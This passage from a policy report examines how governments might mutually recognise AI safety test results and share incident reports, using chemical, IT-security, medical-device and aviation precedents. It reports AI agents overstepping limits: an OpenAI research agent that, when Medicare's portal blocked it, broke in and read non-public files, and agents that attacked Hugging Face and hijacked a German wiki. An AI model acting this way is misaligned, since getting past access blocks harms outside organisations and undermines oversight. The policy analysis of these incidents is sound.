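Members keep a narrow right to refuse test data. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* states that they needn't accept data from a country that has not passed an evaluation. They can therefore refuse data because nobody has vouched for the testers, but not because they dislike the result. An AI arrangement should keep this distinction, because a developer could never rely on one test being enough if a government could reject any result it disliked.

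Countries that accept the same study still decide for themselves which tests they want to see, how to interpret the results, and what to do about the chemical. Suppose a study finds that a pesticide kills fish at low concentrations. A country with trout rivers can ban it and a desert country can allow it in greenhouses, but neither can make the manufacturer repeat the study.

Countries can accept each other's test results and still make their own licensing decisions. Under such an arrangement for AI, a ministry would have to accept another country's finding that a model had completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but could still refuse to license the model. It could also ask for a test that the first country hadn't run, such as one in Swahili.

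The system's weak point is that Good Laboratory Practice concerns how a laboratory organises and documents its work, so a perfectly documented study can still miss an important harm. Chemists limit this risk by agreeing on test methods in detail, which AI testers can't yet do for red-teaming.

### How much the chemicals system saves

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates the net saving from its chemicals programme at about €309.5 million a year, against costs of €8.4 million. Nearly all of the saving comes from tests that companies don't have to repeat. The programme also spares an estimated 32,702 laboratory animals a year from tests of new industrial chemicals, though almost a third of that reduction comes from replacing tests with computer predictions.

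Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the money. Companies introduce eleven new ones a year, each costs €21.5 million to test, and the average company sells in 3.5 regions of the world. The OECD assumes that, without the system, each further region would refuse 35% of the data. The saving is then

11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 further regions × 35% ≈ €207 million.

The 35% is the least certain number here. It comes from surveys of companies, which benefit from the system, and nobody can observe what regulators would have done without it. The OECD considers the figure conservative because countries would be unlikely to accept so much data produced by foreign methods. The exact total is doubtful, but the system almost certainly pays for itself, since even at 10% the saving on pesticides would be €59 million, seven times the cost of the whole programme.

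Few attempts at regulatory cooperation have even this much evidence behind them. BEIS's *Impacts of International Regulatory Cooperation (IRC) initiatives* (2022), a study for the British business ministry, examined twelve initiatives and found little robust evidence that they had produced the expected economic benefits. Some were too recent to assess, and it was hard to establish what would have happened without them. The other three precedents below are therefore better evidence of how recognition works than of how much it saves.

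### Common Criteria certificates for IT security

The Common Criteria are a shared method for testing the security features of products that governments buy, such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. In 1998, five countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates, and the arrangement now has around thirty members.

A manufacturer hires a commercial laboratory that its national scheme has approved. The laboratory tests the product, and the scheme reviews the work and issues the certificate. Members also check each other's schemes periodically. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, a division that would suit an AI arrangement in which most countries have no testers. A country that only accepts certificates still decides which products its own agencies may buy.

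In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement. The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance, and members had recognised certificates up to level 4. They now recognise most certificates only up to level 2. They accept higher levels where they have jointly written detailed requirements for a type of product, so that laboratories in different countries test it in much the same way.

This precedent is discouraging for red-teaming, because the deeper a security test goes, the more it depends on the tester's skill and judgement, and the harder it is for another government to rely on. The 2014 rules address this by recognising shallow tests generally and deep ones only where members have written the details together. For AI, members would first recognise automated capability tests, then red-team results for a few dangers, such as attack code, once they had agreed on what counts as success.

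### One audit for five medical device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program began full operation in 2017. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use it to inspect companies that make products such as pacemakers and insulin pumps. An auditing organisation approved by the regulators visits the manufacturer and checks its procedures once against all the rules that apply to it. If the auditors find a serious problem, they must warn the regulators within days.

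The five countries use the report differently. Canada has required such an audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US regulator accepts the report in place of a routine inspection, but sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. Each country also decides separately whether to approve a device.

The audit covers how the company designs, makes and monitors its devices, not whether a particular pacemaker is safe, so a company with excellent procedures can pass and still sell a bad product. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

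For AI, this approach fits the parts of development that testing a model can't assess, such as how a developer protects its weights or responds to incidents. One audit could answer several governments' questions about these, but it should not count as evidence about what the model can do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft's home aviation authority certifies the design, and foreign authorities then validate the certificate. Under agreements between governments, the foreign authorities examine some features themselves and rely on the home authority for the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other authorities largely relied on its work.

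The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the safety assessment it gave the FAA did not fully reflect the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

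China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash and the EU followed a day later, both before the United States did. A joint review by ten aviation authorities and NASA later found that nobody had evaluated the software as a complete function in the certification documents. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The European authority reviewed the design itself rather than simply accepting this decision, and gave its own approval, with its own conditions, in January 2021.

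Recognition passed one authority's mistake on to the others, and nobody could see it from the certificates before people died. The right to refuse was useful afterwards because Europe still had engineers who could examine an airliner. A country that dismissed its AI testers because it trusted the American institute would have the same legal right, but could do little except ban the model or accept it without checking.

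Aviation authorities still recognize each other's findings after the crashes, but they have become more selective about which features to examine themselves, and they pay more attention to anything new. AI ministries could likewise accept foreign results on familiar abilities and check for themselves when a model can do something no earlier model could.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

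Approving every developer or model internationally would require a large organisation with access to many secrets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether a country had put the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. The country's own regulator would deal with the companies, so fewer trade secrets would leave the country. A government without enough inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

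Trager and colleagues suggest that certified countries should have to refuse imports with AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, or lose their own certification. The conditions could also include a ban on exporting AI chips to uncertified countries. Normally each government hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this rule a government that failed to punish would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of one large market could lead to the scheme's collapse.

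The proposal lets governments choose how to meet the standards, but its worked example would restrict them considerably. The example requires licences for large models, the firms that train them and large data centres. The threshold for models could be 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's. The American order of June 2026 rules out a mandatory licence, so the United States could not obtain a certificate on those terms.

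The trade bans seem even less plausible. Customs officers can't tell whether an AI model helped produce a car part or an advertisement. Governments also seem unlikely to ban products made with American AI when their own companies depend on it.

The proposal's most useful idea, that an outside body can examine whether a national regulator does its job, would work without the bans. The OECD already does this with the programmes that inspect laboratories. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It judges countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and publishes lists of those with weak systems. Evaluators of an AI institute could ask whether its tests had ever found anything serious, and whether its government had acted on the findings.

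### Foreign assessment bodies under the EU's AI Act

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already lets the EU authorise foreign assessment bodies to do the work of European "notified bodies", the organisations that check some products before sale. The foreign bodies must come from a country with which the EU has concluded an agreement, and they must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

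This does not cover general-purpose models, because the duties for those models are in a separate chapter that doesn't use notified bodies. Notified bodies assess some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools and AI in medical devices, but providers of most other high-risk systems assess themselves.

A developer can still send the AI Office a report by Britain's AISI, but Article 39 gives the report no special standing. The Code of Practice probably offers an easier route to acceptance, because its signatories already need outside evaluators for many models. The AI Office could publish the conditions under which it would treat a foreign institute's results as sufficient. It has only 36 evaluators and could use the help, and it would keep the power to ask for more.

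### Counting the test campaigns

Suppose eight countries each require a full test of every frontier model before its release, and six developers each release three models a year. Those 18 releases would need 144 testing campaigns a year, where a campaign is all the testing one country requires for one release.

With full recognition, one campaign per release is enough, so the total falls to 18. Countries will probably want to add some tests, such as ones in their own languages. If each of the other seven countries adds tests equal to 20% of a campaign, each release takes 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 campaigns, and the total is about 43.

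| Situation | Campaigns per release | Campaigns a year |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition | 8 | 144 |
| Full recognition | 1 | 18 |
| Recognition with 20% supplements | 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 | about 43 |
| The same, but one country insists on its own full test | 1 + 6 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.2 | about 58 |
| No agreement, but countries accept 65% of foreign results anyway | 1 + 7 × 0.35 = 3.45 | about 62 |

Recognition with supplements saves 70% of the work compared with no recognition. The supplements make up about 25 of the remaining 43 campaigns. Cutting each supplement to 10% of a full campaign would bring the total down to about 31. Members could do this by sharing the supplements too, so that France and Canada, for example, don't both pay for a test in French.

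The last row uses the OECD's assumption about pesticides for AI. If regulators would accept 65% of foreign results without any agreement, the baseline is 62 campaigns, and recognition with supplements saves only 19. The 65% seems too high for AI, where methods are much less settled than in chemistry. But the drop from 144 to 43 measures the benefit of recognition only if countries would otherwise accept none of each other's results.

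The figure of 144 is also unrealistic because most governments couldn't run the campaigns. If only three of the eight countries have capable institutes, then without recognition those three run 54 campaigns between them and the other five have no results. Recognition would let those five use other countries' results, which they could not have produced themselves. That is its main benefit to them, and the table doesn't count it.

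### Verdier's conditions for success

Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, asks when recognition between countries is likely to last. Recognition goes further in finance than in chemicals, because a government accepts another's regulation as a substitute for its own. A foreign stockbroker can then do business while mostly following its home country's rules.

Verdier compares two ways of organising this. The EU has strong common institutions that write rules and check whether members obey them. The United States and Australia, which signed an agreement in 2008, had no such institutions and relied on choosing a suitable partner, watching each other and renegotiating periodically. He thinks the European way is unlikely to work elsewhere. An agreement between two countries has a chance if:

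- their markets are well developed, and their regulators have similar aims and comparable means;
- enough companies want access to the other country's market;
- the regulators cooperate closely in supervision and enforcement.

He also considers such an agreement a poor tool for raising standards in a weaker partner.

Recognising another country's AI test results is less demanding than recognition in finance, because each country still makes its own decision about the model. Similar aims therefore matter less: a government that wants to promote AI and one that wants to restrain it can both use an accurate count of the hacking tasks a model completed. But comparable competence matters just as much as in finance, and the joint exercises are only early evidence of it.

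Companies have little demand for recognition of test results at the moment, because they can already sell a model in most countries without any government test. Verdier expects exporters to push governments towards recognition when separate national rules keep them out of a market, so demand should be stronger where testing is compulsory. For example, a developer that needs outside evaluators under both the EU's Code and Illinois law would much prefer to hire them once.

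Close cooperation between regulators is also doubtful. Under the American-Australian agreement, regulators share detailed information and consult each other as problems arise, but the recent dispute over British access to American models suggests that even close allies can't count on such cooperation in AI.

#### Lenient testers

A country benefits when others accept its test results, and it can benefit more by testing its own developers leniently. Other governments can read its laws, but they can't easily see whether its testers are competent, independent or diligent. Verdier cites the American regulators who failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Iceland's bank supervisor before the 2008 collapse. A foreign partner probably wouldn't have noticed either failure before the losses occurred.

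Financial regulators can withdraw recognition after a partner's lapse. The threat of withdrawal deters only a partner that values future market access more than a quick gain. Withdrawal is also a weak remedy for AI, since the first visible failure might be a major cyberattack.

Random repeats would be a better deterrent. If one country tests 12 of the year's 18 releases and its partners repeat a random 10% of all campaigns, the chance that they repeat at least one of its 12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. This would add fewer than two campaigns a year on average. The partners would need access to the model, so a recognition agreement would have to guarantee that access for repeats.

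#### Pressure to adopt the same rules

Recognition can also make countries' rules more alike, even though it is supposed to let them differ. Verdier quotes a senior Canadian regulator who said that an earlier agreement with the United States put considerable pressure on Canada to keep its rules broadly similar. When the United States tightened its corporate law after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Canada adopted comparable standards. Australia doesn't appear to have needed substantive reforms for its agreement.

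An AI arrangement can limit this pressure by making recognition depend only on the quality of the testing. Members should not be able to threaten to stop accepting Canadian results because they dislike Canada's rules on chatbots.

### Models that change after the test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may change after it has been tested. Within weeks, a developer may train it further, loosen a filter or connect it to new tools, so a result that eight countries have accepted may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find more effective ways to use it.

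Common Criteria members have dealt with a milder form of this problem for years. A certificate applies to one version of a product. After a small change, the manufacturer explains the effect on security, and the certifying body can extend the certificate to the new version. A large change requires a new evaluation. Certificates normally expire after five years, which would be far too long for a frontier model.

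Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend reviewing major version updates and testing again after corrective action. Members would have to define "major" in advance, or developers would tend to call every update minor. Further training and new tools should probably always count as major. If a developer has changed only a filter, testers need to repeat only the tests that were run with safeguards on.

Countries need to recognize each other's retests as much as the original campaign. Suppose each of the 18 releases has four updates a year, and checking an update takes 10% as much work as a campaign. If one institute checks each update for everyone, the total rises from about 43 campaigns to about 50. If all eight countries check every update themselves, it rises to about 101, which removes most of the saving.

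The compulsory page of the test report should therefore also list the tools the model had and give an expiry date, perhaps six months away. The developer would have to report every change before that date. Members could then check whether a result still applied before using it in a licensing decision.

### Too few competent testers

Countries can accept each other's test results only if they have reason to trust the testers, and there aren't many such testers. In the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming, system evaluation and safety audits. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. More than half of the 24 are high-income countries, so the worldwide shares are probably lower.

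If each developer's home country did the testing, the work would also be spread very unevenly. Suppose four of the six developers in the example are American. The American institute would then run 12 of the 18 campaigns on its small budget, and seven other governments would have to trust it to resist political pressure. The members could assign some American models to Britain or Singapore, but only if the American government allowed it.

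The older systems handle the shortage by leaving most chemical tests, security tests and device audits to private laboratories and auditors, which public bodies inspect. An AI arrangement could approve third-party evaluators such as METR in the same way, and the few government institutes could spend more of their time checking evaluators and repeating a sample of their tests. Countries without testers could join as members that only accept results.

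This would bring in more testers, but it would also create the conflict of interest found in device audits, because a developer could hire whichever evaluator was least likely to find problems. A government institute could instead assign the evaluator and collect the fee from the developer. The institute would also have to ensure that approved evaluators could handle classified or dangerous material, which might exclude many of them from the most important tests.

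Some tests can't enter the system yet. Other countries can treat results from the classified American hacking benchmark as useful intelligence, but they should not promise to accept them in place of their own tests.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and gradually exploring recognition of each other's results. Recognition could sensibly begin with automated capability tests, between two or three institutes that have already compared their scores on an open model. Each could accept the others' results for a trial year while still repeating a few of the tests, and later add red-teaming for dangers where their findings agreed.

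## Reporting incidents across borders and revising the arrangement

Some failures will get past any set of tests, and they often cause harm outside the developer's country. The developer's home regulator can demand an explanation, but the government of the affected country has less power over the company and may not even know about the failure.

In 2026 this happened to Germany and Australia. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company then said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Much more is public about the Australian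 case, because the government released its emails and text messages at a senator's request.

### The Medicare portal case

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, research public spending on medicine. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to Medicare's statistics portal. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in, read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor".

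Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on the released documents. They are in eastern Australian time, so the breach is dated 19 June, although most accounts use the American date, 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
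| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |
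| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only because it was reviewing old runs after other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It attributed the 29 days between discovering the breach and sending the email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for public tips, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

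At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. By then OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That faster notice suggests that a month's wait was avoidable.

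### What the reporting deadlines would have changed

Suppose the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had all applied to the breach, and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the latest date that fits the documents. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

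| Rule | Time allowed | Report due by | Days gained | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | An office in the state's financial services department |
| EU Code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California | 15 days | 27 August | 14 | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

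If OpenAI had also told Services Australia by New York's deadline, and the agency had reacted as quickly as it did, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August. The flaw instead stayed open until 15 September, and those 26 days mattered because other attackers could have used it.

The two American laws would probably not have required a report, even if New York's had been in force. California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's definition, in the State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), is nearly the same. The EU Code is more likely to cover the case, since it lists cyberattacks and applies to development before release. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that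 the AI Act's definition of a serious incident nearly always requires harm to have occurred, so a break-in that exposed file names and aggregate figures might not qualify.

The time limits also start at different moments. California's starts when a company discovers an incident, so the company can argue that it is still checking whether one occurred. New York's starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and the EU Code includes cases in which the developer suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". OpenAI could hardly have justified a month of validation under the New York or EU wording.

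None of the three rules would have required anyone to send the report to Australia, so the Australian government would have had to rely on an official in California, New York or the EU choosing to share it. California may pass reports to its governor and legislature, state agencies and the federal government. New York may pass them to "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign government, but New York isn't required to share them.

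No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, which make up nearly two-thirds of the delay. OpenAI was also slow to notice the Hugging Face attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI found out well after others had contained the threat. A deadline that runs from discovery can also give a developer a reason not to look for incidents. Members should therefore pair it with a duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet. OpenAI told the hearing that it now monitors them in real time during training.

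An arrangement needs deadlines for governments as well as developers, because the Australian side had its own delays. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. After reading it, the agency took four days to close the portal and eight to involve the AI Safety Institute. Such delays weren't unusual for the agency. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 data breaches the agency had reported to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them.

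### What a common report should contain

Members should first agree on what counts as an incident, because the definition determines which events get reported. It should include near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

Gomez and colleagues tried out eight criteria on ten cases. Their results suggest that the definition should also cover three kinds of event that would call for an international response before anyone has confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, to which countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

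The criteria also group small incidents that share a cause. Grok, for example, produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole series at 4 or 5. EU rules already require banks to group computer failures this way.

Some harms are continuous, with no start or end to report. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and reporting abnormal changes. A rise to 0.14%, for example, would mean another 500,000 people.

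Ten cases are a small test, and the same people wrote the criteria and chose the cases. The criteria led them to discard an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, though many governments would want to hear about such a plot. Members should let any government report an event that falls outside the definition.

A severity scale should rate actual harm and possible harm separately. Services Australia rated the impact of the portal breach as "low", which was fair given the data involved. The possible harm was greater, because an agent that breaks into a statistics portal when refused access might do the same to a hospital. A foreign government that saw only the rating for actual harm would have had little reason to read further.

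Members could require developers to send a short first notice within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Developers would mark anything they didn't yet know as unknown. Early reports are often wrong, and officials could receive so many that they miss the serious ones. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. But a one-page notice is easy to correct, and the two severity ratings would help officials decide which to read first. The notice should give the times of the event and its discovery in universal time. Otherwise two governments could log the same breach under 18 and 19 June and count it twice.

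The developer should send the notice to its home regulator, the harmed organisation and a single contact point in that organisation's country. The contact point needs staff at all hours and should have to acknowledge the notice within a day. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, the agency's page for security tips, states that it isn't for reporting cyber-attacks and refers those to the Australian Signals Directorate. OpenAI could have found the right contact without a published list, but a list would remove any excuse for missing it. Members could test the list twice a year with an unannounced message.

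Confidentiality encourages reporting, but it can also hide failures. Both American laws exempt incident reports from public records requests and provide for anonymised yearly summaries. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance has limits. Australia's taskforce is examining whether the breach was a crime, and a company that fears prosecution has a reason to delay reporting until it has consulted its lawyers. Members could agree not to use reports as evidence but still let prosecutors gather their own.

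The parties should also set a date for publication. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement, which would have given each side a veto. The parties could keep technical details secret until the flaw is fixed, and disclose the incident itself after, say, 60 days.

The EU Code is strong on follow-up. Developers must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report covers the chain of events, the root cause, the failed safeguards and any related near misses. For an international arrangement, the developer should also include enough of the transcript for another institute to try to reproduce the behaviour.

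The EU Code comes closest of the existing schemes to a complete reporting procedure, but it lacks a severity scale and any route to governments outside the EU. The best starting point for the reporting form is the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident, narrowed by OECD staff and experts from 88, and leaves each country to respond under its own law. The framework can't replace the Code because it doesn't require anyone to report and sets no deadlines. The two should fit together fairly well, because draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on high-risk systems already aims to follow the OECD wherever possible. Members could use the OECD's form with a shortened version of the Code's timetable, and add foreign recipients.

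### When to revise the shared tests

A serious incident is also evidence about the tests. Nobody had told the agent in the Medicare case to hack anything, so a test that measured only whether it could hack on request would have missed the problem, however well institutes ran it. After such an incident, members should add a test in which a website blocks an agent doing an ordinary research task. The Network's guide doesn't yet cover propensity tests of this kind.

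An incident doesn't always mean that a test was badly designed, though. Suppose an agent breaks into a website once in a million runs. A test of 100 runs has a 0.01% chance of catching this. A developer with a billion runs can expect 1,000 break-ins, and that scale is realistic, since OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs. No affordable test can find behaviour that rare, so members would do better to collect figures from developers' own monitoring than to lengthen the test.

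The table proposes events that should trigger a review. The numbers are starting points that members would have to adjust with experience.

| Event | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test has become too easy | New models from three developers in a row complete over 90% of tasks | Bring in harder tasks |
| The test missed something | A model that raised no concern causes a serious incident or near miss | Try to reproduce it, then add a test or more monitoring |
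| Questions have leaked | Private tasks appear online or in training data | Replace them and mark the affected results |
| Models recognise the test | Transcripts show this in over 5% of runs | Make the set-up more realistic |
| Institutes disagree | Scores for one model differ by over 10 points without explanation | Stop recognising results from that test until they find the cause |
| Models gain a new ability or tool | No existing test covers it | Add a provisional test |

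Members should prepare the harder tasks in advance, because a test can go from too hard to too easy with a single new model, as happened with AISI's Zero Energy network.

Some faults won't set off any trigger, so members also need regular reviews. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it at set intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. California's technology department must assess the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year. Two years is reasonable for the text of an agreement but much too long for a set of hacking tasks. A technical committee could review the tests every six months and make urgent changes immediately, provided these lapse after 90 days unless members confirm them.

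Each revision of the test tasks makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If one model completes 92% of the old tasks and the next model completes 55% of the new ones, those two scores alone don't show which model is more capable. Institutes should run both sets of tasks on at least one model before they retire the old set.

### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Members can keep meeting and publishing reports long after the arrangement has stopped being useful. They can watch for this by making a few simple counts each year.

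Participants in the arrangement can count how many test results a ministry consulted before deciding whether to issue a licence, warn the public or ask a developer for a fix. The count should include results that a ministry read before deciding not to act. If most results go unread, the tests may not address what ministries need to know, or the reports may arrive after the decisions have been made.

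Repeated tests, other than the agreed random checks, are another sign that the arrangement needs revising. In the earlier example, recognition with supplements needed about 43 test campaigns a year, compared with 62 under informal acceptance alone. If the actual total rises towards 62, members have stopped trusting each other and the agreement saves almost nothing.

Members should also count refusals of access. A few are normal if the reasons are clear. An unexplained refusal, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, is more serious because the other members can't tell whether it will happen again.

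Members can also record how each government first heard of an incident. If it heard from a journalist, as with the German wiki, the reporting system failed even if the paperwork arrived later. A year without reports is harder to interpret, since it could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked. Members can ask developers how many runs they monitored, because finding no incidents in a billion runs is good news but finding none in a thousand is very weak evidence of safety.

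If these signs persist for a year despite attempts to fix them, members should move to a looser form of cooperation. They could, for instance, stop recognising each other's results and go back to exchanging methods and warnings. This would be embarrassing, but ministers would be worse off if they kept relying on a recognition system that no longer works.

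## Choosing the members and the forum

An arrangement's membership affects how quickly it can reach agreement, how much its members are willing to tell each other, and how many of the people at risk it covers. Covering more of those people means including governments that don't trust each other, which slows agreement and limits what members share. An official will therefore probably need more than one forum.

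### Fort's three membership models

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups that could write safety standards for frontier models. It rates each on responsiveness (how fast the group can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether countries and other interested parties would trust the result) and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
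|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC | Low | High | Low | Methods for interpreting how models work |

The Seoul signatories are ten mostly rich countries and the EU. Fort expects them to work quickly and thinks other countries might copy their standards, but China could reject standards it had no part in writing. The ISO/IEC committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. But ISO typically revises a standard only every five years, and the national bodies on the committee know much less about AI than the testing institutes. Fort would use all three groups at once and have the institutes keep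 the groups' work consistent.

Some of these pairings are doubtful. Thresholds are a poor first task for the Seoul group because even friendly countries accept different amounts of risk. The group could more easily agree on test methods. Interpretability is an odd task for a slow committee with little expertise, especially since NIST, which Fort cites, thinks the subject needs more basic research first. The committee is much better suited to common terminology, which Fort also assigns to it.

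The ratings are also dated. In 2024 Fort could reasonably treat the Seoul signatories as like-minded states, but the dispute over British access to American models has since shown how quickly trust between two of them can weaken. Fort's criteria also don't cover whether members can trust each other with sensitive results or whether anyone can enforce what they agree to, and an official needs to know both.

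### Six forums compared

The table below adds these two criteria and applies all five to six forums. The ratings are judgements.

| Forum | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Trust with sensitive results | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | High | High if both countries have institutes | Low | High, but either side can withdraw | Very low |
| G7 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Very low |
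| The Network | Medium | High | Fairly low | Medium | None |
| Coalition of states and companies | Medium | High | Medium | Low | None |
| UN body | Low | Low at first | High | Low | Low unless the great powers consent |
| US–China channel | Medium | High | Low | Low | None |

Two governments can agree quickly and share secrets through existing channels. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, calls its partnership with the US government "very robust" because both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The access dispute casts doubt on his assessment.

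The G7 includes the United States, and its June 2026 summit at Évian brought together political leaders and AI executives. But the G7 has no testers of its own, and any joint statement needs American consent. The Network has testers, but Kenya is its only member from outside the richer countries. A coalition that includes companies brings in the people who build the models, but a developer is unlikely to want its rivals to see the weaknesses in its unreleased model.

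A UN body would have the broadest membership, but it would take years to set up. Cihon and colleagues use trade talks to give a rough idea of how adding parties slows a negotiation. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, or about 3.3 percentage points a month. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, or about 0.4 points a month. The comparison exaggerates the effect of adding parties, since the later round covered much more than tariffs. But even a third of 91 months would be too long to spend agreeing on a test of frontier models.

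None of the six forums can fine a developer or take a model off the market. An official should therefore choose a forum mainly for its speed, expertise, legitimacy and handling of secrets, and leave enforcement to national governments and the EU, which have those powers under their own laws.

#### One body or many

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, consider it premature to centralize AI governance. They prefer many overlapping forums, which can respond faster and keep working if one fails. They expect allies to cooperate most deeply and wider groups to find less common ground.

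When there are many forums, poorer governments can't afford to take part in all of them, as Cihon and colleagues point out. If six forums each met four times a year, a ministry with two AI specialists would have to cover 24 meetings a year. Separate bodies can also work against each other. For years the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. But a single body is easier for companies to capture, and Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it might block better attempts.

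The case for several forums is stronger for testing, because the tasks need such different memberships. Two or three institutes can exchange transcripts of successful attacks. The Network can write methods, because these are mostly public. Incident warnings should go to every country they concern, including rivals. A UN body could give countries without testers a say and help them build expertise without needing access to secrets.

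### The Paris Declaration

The most ambitious attempt to bring states and companies together is the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. President Macron gathered about fifty participants, some by video, to follow up on the talks at Évian. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign the declaration.

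Early press reports disagreed about who had signed. BetaKit, for instance, counted six governments and ten companies. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine of each:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
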